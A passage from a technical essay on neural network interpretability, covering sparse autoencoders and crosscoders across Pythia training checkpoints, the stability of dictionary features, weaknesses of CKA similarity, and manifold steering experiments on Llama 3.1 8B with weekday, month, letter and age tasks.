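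Nobody chose the properties that vary in a language model's training text, so the axes have to come from the activations. Single units make poor axes because many respond to several unrelated things. A layer can hold more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, if few are active at once. For example, two units can hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart. An input with only the second feature then produces the activations $(-0.5, 0.87)$, which are nonzero in both units.

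A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such directions. It has a dictionary of many more directions $d_i$ than the layer has units. For an activation vector $x$, it computes how active each dictionary entry is and rebuilds $x$ from the active ones:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x = c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions and the constants to minimize

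$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many entries. With three entries in the right directions, the example needs only one of them. Researchers usually call the entries "features", but an entry is a direction that helped reconstruct activations, and whether it matches a property of the input is a separate question.

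Training a new autoencoder at every checkpoint doesn't give a path, because entry 500 in one dictionary has no connection with entry 500 in the next. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, start each autoencoder from the previous one and train it a little further, so that an entry keeps its number. A *crosscoder* instead fits all checkpoints together. Take one token in a text and let $a^t(x)$ be the layer's activations for it at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of entry activations, then rebuilds each checkpoint with that checkpoint's own directions:

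$$f_i(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_i^t\cdot a^t(x)+b_i\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=c^t+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^t .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak activations to zero. The sparsity penalty grows with $f_i(x)$ times the length of $d_i^t$, so the crosscoder shortens $d_i^t$ at checkpoints where the entry doesn't help. The vectors $d_i^t$ for one entry form a path across checkpoints. Their length indicates when the entry is present, and their direction shows whether it rotates.

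### When entries appear, rotate and settle

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to follow a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B over 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 entries for a layer of 768 units. Some entries existed in the random starting network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Once formed, most lasted for over 60 percent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so an entry that began at step 1,000 and lasted that long survived almost to the end of training.

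Ge and colleagues also report that, in general, an entry's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, whereas later directions rotated gradually and stayed noticeably similar to the first ones after step 1,000. But the measured entries formed around step 1,000, and their vectors were short before then. The direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise, and unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the apparent turn may only mark when the entries appeared. The slower rotation afterwards is easier to believe, but Angular CKA would not detect it if all the entries rotated together.

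In Pythia-6.9B, entries that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while entries for repeated sequences, which support copying, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues identified these types with fixed rules, such as requiring the same preceding token in over 80 percent of the strongest examples while the current token varies. They based the more general claim that complex entries peak later on a language model's complexity scores for 100 entries. The scores had a correlation of 0.309 with peak timing, so they account for only about a tenth of its variation.

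Xu and colleagues saw a similar order in Pythia-410M. Entries for a single token, such as "century", existed from the start, while entries for groups of related words formed gradually. One entry at first responded to "firm" in both "hold firm" and "the US firm", but by the end it responded only when the word meant a company.

To measure this process, the researchers took the 25 text positions that activated each entry most at the final checkpoint. At every checkpoint, they computed the average similarity of the activations at these positions and subtracted the similarity at random positions. The score started high for single tokens and rose gradually for broader concepts. It would rise somewhat even if no concept were forming, because the researchers chose positions that activate the same entry in the final dictionary. They found the same pattern when they tracked backwards from the last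 checkpoint, but this tests the effect of the order in which the autoencoders were trained, not the effect of how the positions were chosen.

According to Xu and colleagues, a dictionary entry's direction often continues to drift after its meaning has settled. They call this counter-intuitive, but it is consistent with later weights adjusting along with the direction. The drift may also come from the autoencoder, which trains further at every checkpoint. Training the autoencoder for the same extra time on one unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the drift it causes.

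It is unclear how abrupt the changes are. Xu and colleagues describe mostly gradual formation, Ge and colleagues found both slow and fast cases, and Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report clear thresholds in *The Birth of Knowledge*. Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so nobody can closely follow the change around step 1,000 in these models. He and colleagues found that the output weights also reorganize between about steps 500 and 1,600. Because so much changes at once, a structure and an ability appearing together is weaker evidence that they are connected than Saphra suggests.

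### Removing entries from the network

Ge and colleagues tested such connections with grammar. Given "The teachers near the desk", the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each entry, they compared its activation on this text with its activation on a version with a singular subject $\tilde x$, and multiplied the difference by the entry's effect on the model's preference $m$:

$$\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

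If an entry has activation 3 for the plural and 0 for the singular, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the preference for "are", its score is 1.5. (In practice, they averaged the effect over ten points between the two texts.)

They then removed the highest-scoring entries at every checkpoint, or kept only those. A few tens of entries were enough to destroy or restore performance on the agreement task, and random entries had far less effect. Entries for plural nouns appeared first. Entries that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, came later, and the largest contributor alternated among them.

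This experiment is the best evidence that the entries affect the network's behavior, but Ge and colleagues overstate it when they call the selected entries necessary and sufficient for all tasks. In one task, the model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top entries damaged performance on this task, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that keeping only those entries did not restore it. The experiment also doesn't test whether the entries' labels are correct. Removing an entry labelled "plural subject" would do the same damage if the entry actually responded to something that usually accompanies plural subjects.

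A model can rearrange its features without becoming more accurate. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time and found that entries developed from detectors of particular word pieces into detectors of grammatical categories, even after accuracy had levelled off. One entry for the word piece "man" had a substantial estimated effect after 1 billion training tokens, almost none after 4 billion, and a substantial effect again after 286 billion. The entry could represent one feature that faded and returned, or two features that the crosscoder merged.

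### What the labels rest on

In concept space, the names of the properties are reliable because the researchers drew the circles themselves, but it doesn't show properties they didn't vary. A dictionary can find properties nobody anticipated, which researchers then have to name. Xu and colleagues labelled entries by hand after reading the texts that activated each one most, and they acknowledge that this is subjective. Ge and colleagues based their labels on summaries of such texts.

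A convincing label doesn't show that a network has learned a feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the resulting entries still received high scores for how well an automatic description predicted their activations. But unlike with a trained network, few of the entries reappeared when the researchers trained the autoencoder again from another random start.

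For the trained GPT-2, they trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two entries matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). An entry was stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The table compares several types of autoencoder with 16,384 entries each. TopK has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

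| Type | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Xu and colleagues used the first type, and Ge and colleagues adapted JumpReLU for their crosscoders, so both tracking studies relied on relatively stable designs. Longer training made the TopK autoencoders more stable only up to a point, and about 8 percent of their entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

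Other settings gave very different results. Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M from three seeds in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). With 64 active entries per token, 64 percent of entries matched in both other runs, but only 3 percent did with 256. Most entries in the dictionary with 256 active per token were rarely or never active, but only about 16 percent of the rest were stable. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose, in which two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their entries. Both 2026 studies used the same data in the same order for every seed, which probably makes matches more likely.

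An unstable entry can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries from different runs occupied much the same lower-dimensional regions, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but entries for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The circles in networks that add numbers pose the same difficulty. A circle lies in a plane with no preferred axes, so a dictionary has to divide it into directions, and a dictionary trained from another random start may divide it differently.

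Unstable entries in GPT-2 also mattered less for reconstructing activations and predicting the next token, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Leaving them out may therefore do little harm. Lim and colleagues could predict from a single run which entries were stable. Given one stable and one unstable entry, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor of stability was having close neighbours in the dictionary, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be more stable.

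A large dictionary may split a single feature into entries that cover different periods of training, making it look as if one feature disappeared and another appeared. Ge and colleagues found three entries that all responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different period. In dictionaries with 6,144 to 98,304 entries, almost exactly one such entry was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total number over training grew with the size of the dictionary. Some of the grammar entries that replaced one another as the largest contributor could also be a single feature, since two of them mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk".

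Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two Pythia-160M models trained from other random seeds, on a different text collection, and with half as many checkpoints. Entries began to form around step 1,000 each time. The repetitions support the timing for the population as a whole, but don't show that any particular entry would reappear with the same timing. Training several crosscoders on the same checkpoints and matching their entries would test that directly.

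## Networks that behave alike but differ in geometry

Two dictionaries can describe the same activations in different terms. Networks that give the same answers can also have different activations, for example when a layer gains a colour unit that the output ignores. This is a more serious problem for interpreting a path, because a long path need not mean that the network has learned anything.

### Shifting part of the cloud

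Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show how to produce such a change on purpose. Take a layer's centred activation matrix $X$, leave the activations for some inputs where they are, and move the activations for all the others a distance $\delta$ in one direction $v$. As $\delta$ grows, the CKA between the original layer and the shifted one approaches

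$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{R}\,,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay, $\bar x_S$ is their average activation vector, and $R$ is the participation ratio of the original layer. If the next layer gives no weight to direction $v$, the shift has no effect on anything the network does afterwards.

In the example of the four squares, the layer starts with one unit for size and one for colour. We then add a third unit that outputs $\delta$ for the large red and small blue squares and 0 for the other two. Its outgoing weights are zero, so the network's output doesn't change. The representations of the large blue and small red squares don't move, and their average is zero, so CKA between the original and new layers falls towards 0 as $\delta$ grows. When $\delta$ is twice the gap between large and small, the Angular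 CKA distance between the two layers is 70.5 degrees.

CKA falls because the shift puts a lot of variance into one direction, which then dominates the score. With 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 100, CKA drops to 0.001 if the representation of just one image, initially of average size, moves far enough.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away in a random direction. Linear CKA soon dropped below 0.2, as did two versions with a nonlinear kernel. A third, which compares only very close neighbours, did not change.

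The paper calls the necessary shifts relatively small, but that depends on what they are compared with. The construction implies that CKA passes 0.2 at a shift of about 11, while two random points in the same cube are about 13 apart. A shift of that size substantially changes the cloud as a whole, even if each cube keeps its shape. The choice of distance also matters a lot. At a shift of 11, the two versions are 79 degrees apart in Angular CKA but only 28 in angular shape distance.

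The effect also appeared in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues moved the activations for one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still label over 90 percent of the images correctly from either set. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but the shift had to be much larger.

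Such outliers occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues that traced the high similarity between late layers of large networks to a few dominant images. A training path measured in Angular CKA could therefore get longer because the activations for a few images grew.

### Choosing the similarity scores in advance

Researchers often present CKA as a map, a table of scores for every pair of layers in a network. Davari and colleagues chose a target map and further trained a network, already trained on CIFAR-10, so that its own map would match the target. One term of the loss penalized the difference between the two maps, and another kept the outputs close to those of the original network.

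| Target for the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |
| Drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, or a sword | 85.3–85.7% |

They also gave wide ResNets the maps of thin ones with little drop in accuracy. In one of the manipulated networks, they found that the representations of some images from a single class had moved away from those of all the other images. This is the change the theorem uses, and further training produced it even though the loss did not specifically require it.

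A high CKA score is also poor evidence that two networks have learned equally useful features. The early layers of a network trained on the correct labels had a high CKA with those of both a network trained on random labels and an untrained network, although their filters looked completely different. This can happen because CKA only compares which images each network places close together, and very different filters can place the same images close together.

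Davari and colleagues accept that ordinary networks may never undergo some of these changes, and they don't conclude that CKA is useless. They urge the most caution for models whose training procedure is unknown. There is less reason for caution when comparing successive checkpoints of one run. They recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures.

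A stronger remedy is to test the measures against behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared similarity scores with differences in accuracy. According to Davari and colleagues' summary of that work, CKA barely changed when low-variance directions were removed, even when a classifier trained on the remaining activations did much worse. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, tests whether a measure rises and falls with differences in the models' predictions. It also tests whether the measure can distinguish groups of models designed to be alike within a group and different between groups.

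Tests of this kind can expose a bad measure, but agreement with predictions can't be the only standard. A measure that matched the predictions perfectly would provide no more information than comparing the predictions directly.

### One function, many hidden layers

Linear networks are simple enough that we can work out exactly how far behaviour determines representation. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study a network with two weight matrices, which turns the input $x$ into hidden activations $W_1x$ and then into the output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations to $QW_1x$ but leaves the output unchanged, since $W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1 = W_2W_1$.

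Suppose a network receives two numbers, $s=\pm1$ for size and $k=\pm1$ for colour, and has to return both. The simplest network copies them, so its hidden activations are $(s,k)$. Network A triples the size and divides the colour by three, which gives $(3s,\,k/3)$. Network B divides the size by three and triples the colour, which gives $(s/3,\,3k)$. The output weights of A and B undo this scaling, so all three networks compute the same function. But A and B are 88.6 degrees apart in Angular CKA, where the maximum is 90.

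A hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights keep it from affecting the output. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without increasing the training error. The task was to place each item in a hierarchy, which the elephant shape did not reflect.

Further conditions on the weights can remove most of this freedom. One is to require the smallest possible sum of squared weights. If the hidden layer multiplies size by $q_1$ and colour by $q_2$, and the output weights divide by the same factors, the sum is

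$$q_1^2+\frac1{q_1^2}+q_2^2+\frac1{q_2^2}.$$

The minimum is 4, where both factors are 1 or −1. Networks A and B have a sum of 18.2. Rotating the hidden layer costs nothing, but a rotation leaves the Gram matrix as it is. In general, write the required product as $W_2W_1=USV^\top$, its singular value decomposition. The solutions with the least weight are

$$W_1=R\sqrt S\,V^\top,\qquad W_2=U\sqrt S\,R^\top,$$

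where $R$ has perpendicular columns of length 1 but is otherwise arbitrary. $R$ cancels from the Gram matrix, which depends only on the training data. All these networks are at distance zero from one another under both Angular CKA and the angular shape distance.

Robustness to noise in the weights has a similar effect. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ receive small random errors $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$, the output changes by approximately

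$$\Xi_2W_1x + W_2\Xi_1x .$$

Large hidden activations amplify errors in the output weights, and large output weights amplify errors in the hidden layer. In the example, the expected squared error from noisy weights is proportional to the same sum as before, so it is about 4.6 times as large in networks A and B as in the network that copies its inputs.

All these networks have the same product $W_2W_1$. This product alone determines how noise in the inputs affects the outputs and how accurate the networks are on new inputs.

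| Requirement | Does it fix the Gram matrix? |
|---|---|
| Lowest error on the training data | No |
| Lowest error on new data as well | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Yes |

The two conditions that fix the Gram matrix, robustness to weight noise and smallest weights, don't always give the same matrix. They do when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as size and colour do here. Otherwise, robustness to weight noise gives a geometry that reflects only the targets, while the smallest weights give one that reflects a mixture of input and target structure.

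In a ReLU network, fewer changes leave the output exactly the same. One can renumber units, duplicate them, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. If such a unit responds strongly to only some inputs, it produces the kind of shift that Davari and colleagues describe. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then altered its 1,024 hidden units until their activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image. In separate tests, networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units got worse faster than the originals when the weights became noisy, as the linear theory would suggest.

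The theory describes the available solutions but not which of them training reaches. Gradient descent seems to favour some solutions over others. The MNIST network started from small weights, and its geometry reflected the digit classes before anyone altered it. Weight decay penalizes squared weights directly, so it should also favour the solutions with a fixed Gram matrix. Geometry is probably a better guide to the task in networks trained in these ways than in networks whose training is unknown.

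Even so, a long path doesn't necessarily reflect learning. Suppose training first arrives at network A, and weight decay then gradually evens out its two layers. The hidden layer would move 44 degrees in Angular CKA while the outputs stayed almost the same.

### Equal roles, unequal variance

Ordinary training can also produce a geometry that is misleading about what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small fully connected network on lists of 32 binary inputs. One output had to copy a single input, and a separate output had to give the parity of four other inputs. The two features were statistically independent and equally common, and each determined exactly one output. The trained network computed both perfectly on new data.

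In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the last hidden layer encoded each feature by using the feature's value to predict the layer's activations and recording the share of variance it explained. They found that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

The difference strongly affects distances. In a layer with only these two features, in perpendicular directions and with ten times as much variance along the easy one, losing the hard feature would move the layer 5.7 degrees in Angular CKA, while losing the easy one would move it 84.3 degrees. Either loss would leave one of the two outputs no better than guessing.

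The imbalance arises partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the imbalance arises because a network can compute parity from different intermediate patterns, which spreads the variance associated with parity over several directions. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first, but not if it had learned both features together.

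The variance of the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the hard feature was improving fastest. On a training path, this growth would look like continued change in the easy feature, even though the network's accuracy on it had stopped changing almost at the start.

Similar imbalances appeared in other settings. Features present in 10 percent of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, those reported earlier usually took up more variance near the output. Some networks showed the opposite imbalance. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape much more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. In fully connected networks, combining moderate dropout with the Adam optimizer left the hard feature with a slight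 advantage.

The same imbalance appears in the principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest components of the fully connected network's hidden layer, accuracy was perfect on the easy feature and at chance on the hard one. Recovering any of the hard feature took at least four components. A plot of the first two shows two clean clusters, so the network appears to do only one simple thing. The same effect may explain why the language models could still answer science questions without their ten strongest directions, although nobody has identified what those directions contained.

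The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Two networks that both computed parities could appear less similar to each other than to a network that only copied inputs. Sparse autoencoders also have this problem, because minimizing reconstruction error favors capturing directions with a lot of variance.

The network used the hard feature, even though the feature was weak. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the feature reversed the network's answer for that feature, and only very large changes affected the other answer. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its two groups of activations were closer together.

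Variance is still informative, though more about what a later layer will learn quickly than about what the network already uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden layer, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the predictions were reliable, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. This supports Kornblith and colleagues' argument that the relative size of directions matters for learning.

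### Two networks that draw the same skull

These results all concern where or how strongly a layer encodes something. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that networks can perform perfectly and still be badly organized inside, a problem they call *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind them. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between concepts.

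Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents of the next generation. A small network generated each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks' weights and added units and connections, without gradient descent or a target picture.

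Kumar and colleagues rewrote an evolved network that draws a skull as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks draw practically identical pictures. Because the input is just a position, any hidden unit's activations over all pixels also form a picture, so one can inspect the entire representation by eye.

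In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has no such symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers. Its units show irregular patches, and the symmetric skull appears only at the output.

In the evolved network, adjusting certain weights one at a time changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes nearly always distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers picked the paper's examples to try to present both networks at their best, but they also published the complete set.

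Kumar and colleagues also found disorder when they looked at principal components and random directions in weight space. This is evidence against the objection that the trained network has the same orderly features in a rotated form, spread over many units. Rotation also can't explain a lack of symmetry. If every unit in a layer is symmetric, each pixel has the same activations as its mirror image, so the corresponding rows of the Gram matrix are equal. No rotation of the units can create or destroy this equality. A rotation could still reveal separate units for the eyes and the mouth, so the objection is stronger against the claim that the trained network isn't factored.

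The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the difference in geometry. The evolved network supplied the target, so the skull is a picture that its structure expresses naturally. Visitors also chose among mutated pictures over many generations, which would favour networks whose mutations produce coherent changes, the property that the weight test measures. And the two networks differ both in how they were searched for and in whether the search had a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley (2011) had already asked, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether setting a target harms the representations that evolution produces. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to cause fracture, and they don't claim that every use of gradient descent does.

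A single picture can't show whether the disorder matters for generalization, because it covers every input the network will ever receive and leaves no new ones on which it could fail. For larger models, Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. In all three attempts, it correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Three attempts at two questions are weak evidence for separate adding mechanisms. The example also shows a difference in behaviour, whereas the skulls matter because the networks that draw them behave alike. Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper meant to start a discussion, and note that such failures become harder to find as models grow.

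### Later work on fractured representations

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem while still using gradient descent. They trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild another network's hidden activations, and penalized that network for activations the autoencoder rebuilt poorly. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty should favour them. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units.

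The method also shortened grokking. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with weight decay and the fastest version of the penalty needed about one-twelfth as many steps to generalize as one trained with weight decay alone, based on the median of eight seeds. Without weight decay, the reduction could exceed a factor of 100. These figures count only the transformer's steps, not the work of training the autoencoder.

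The butterfly result weakens the idea, hinted at by Kumar and colleagues, that only an open-ended search can produce orderly representations. The grokking result shows that favouring compressible activations can help a network generalize on a task with a very regular solution. Lehman and Stanley worked on both papers, so this result isn't an independent confirmation of the hypothesis. It also doesn't establish that fracture delayed the ordinary transformer.

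*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The study trained transformers on artificial sequences produced by several independent processes and tested whether they learned a factored representation, in which each process has its own set of directions perpendicular to the others. The alternative is a joint representation with a direction for every combination, which needs far more dimensions. For example, five independent factors with three states each need 10 dimensions when represented separately and 242 when represented jointly, the same counts as in one of the experiments. The study concludes that transformers learn the factored form. Gradient descent on a conventional objective can therefore produce factored representations, at least when the data consist of clean, independent parts. However, separate directions don't rule out fracture, because a network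 could still use several mechanisms for the same process.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the hypothesis more precisely. Two representations can be equivalent for all observed data and still disagree after an intervention, and the paper identifies fracture with this mismatch. The two skull networks are an example, since they behave identically until someone changes a weight. The networks that use the clock and pizza algorithms are a related case. Even their embeddings can match, but removing some of the circles reveals the difference.

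## Moving activations along a curved path to test what the shape does

Researchers can overwrite some of a layer's activations while the network processes an input, without changing its weights. They call this *steering*, and it can directly test how the geometry of a feature affects the output. If the activations for a feature lie on a curve, researchers can move them along the curve or straight across it and compare the outputs. Both paths lie inside one layer of one trained network, so ordinary straight-line distance applies.

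### Features as directions

Most steering relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Steering by Influence* (2026) lists refusal, truthfulness and gender among the concepts for which researchers have reported such directions. The usual method averages the activations for prompts that show the concept, subtracts the average for prompts that don't, and adds the difference $v$ to the activations $h$ for a new prompt:

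$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), such vectors can be combined, and they sometimes work across tasks or models.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, treats this recipe as a special case of moving along a curve. Let $\gamma(z)$ be the point at position $z$ on the curve. Moving $\alpha$ further along it means adding $\gamma(z+\alpha)-\gamma(z)$, which generally depends on the starting position. If the curve is a straight line, $\gamma(z)=c+zw$, this difference is $\alpha w$ wherever the move starts.

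### Seven days on a circle

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, much as a network trained on modular addition arranges numbers. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* attributes the arrangement to the training text, in which "Monday" appears more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days.

Suppose the circle has radius 1, Monday is at 0 degrees, and each following day is 51.4 degrees further on. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday's position gives a point 1.76 from the centre, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday, rather than Friday's position. Rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees would move every day to the next one.

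A straight path between two days has the same problem as the pizza algorithm, because the midpoint of two points an angle $\theta$ apart on a circle of radius 1 is only $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. On a circle of months, the midpoint of January and July is the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. The midpoint of Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If a linear readout gave each day a score, the scores at this point would be in the right order but only 22 percent of their usual size, so the probabilities would be much more even. For neighbouring days, the midpoint is 0.90 from the centre, so the straight path does little harm.

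Between opposite points, the route around the circle is 1.57 times as long as the straight line, but it is the shortest path that stays on the circle.

### Fitting a curve to activations and another to outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves affect what a model does. The work comes from several universities and the interpretability company Goodfire, which has a stake in the result because it promotes this kind of geometry as a way to understand and control AI models.

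The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Similar tasks involved months, letters and people's ages. They recorded the activations of layer 28 at the last token of each prompt, averaged them over all prompts with the same answer, and kept the 64 strongest principal components. They then drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages, closed for days and months and open for letters and ages.

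They fitted a second curve to the model's output. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of all possible answers, with one extra category for unrelated tokens. They took the square roots of these probabilities, as in the prediction space of Mao and colleagues, and measured the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert \sqrt p-\sqrt q\,\rVert .$$

The seven days form a loop here too, but only because the model gives small probabilities to the wrong days, which are highest for neighbouring days. If it always gave the right day a probability of 1, all seven outputs would be equally far apart and would have no order.

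| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 49 | 84 | 48 | 909 |
| Correlation of distances along the two curves | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Same, with straight distances between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from the output curve, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from the output curve, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

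The high correlations in the second row, which Wurgaft and colleagues interpret as a close match between the two geometries, may partly result from how distance along a curve is calculated. This distance is the sum of the gaps between neighboring points, so it grows with the number of points passed. Two curves that joined the letters in the same random order would therefore also have correlated distances. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order themselves. Repeating the calculation with shuffled orders would show how much of the 0.999 correlation reflects a real match.

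### Steering between two answers

The steering experiment is better evidence. For each pair of answers, the researchers moved the activations from one answer's average to the other's in 50 steps, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts. This produced a path through the space of outputs. At each step, they measured the Bhattacharyya distance from this path to the nearest point on the output curve. The last two rows of the table give the sum of these distances.

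Curved steering stayed closer to the output curve in all four tasks, by an average factor of 2.8. It moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering along a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day.

The sums are easier to judge as averages per step. For weekdays, they correspond to an angle of about 7 degrees from the output curve with curved steering and 11 degrees with straight steering. For ages, the angles are about 26 and 40 degrees. So on average, even straight steering stayed fairly close to the output curve for weekdays, while curved steering still strayed well away from it for ages.

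Whether the jump is a fault depends on the purpose. Both routes are meant to end at the same final answer, so someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" may not care whether the model passes through "Tuesday". The route matters more when the intended state lies partway along it, or when nobody knows in advance how far to push.

### A difference besides the shape

The two methods also overwrote different amounts of the layer. Curved steering replaced only the 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activations alone. Straight steering replaced all 4,096 activations with a mixture of two averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. This difference could explain some of the factor of 2.8. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

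Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* on the same four tasks, using the version of the model trained to follow instructions. They also tested a third path, found by training a small network to place activations close together if they lead to similar outputs. For this path, they replaced all 4,096 activations. Their scores are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.

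| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Departure, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
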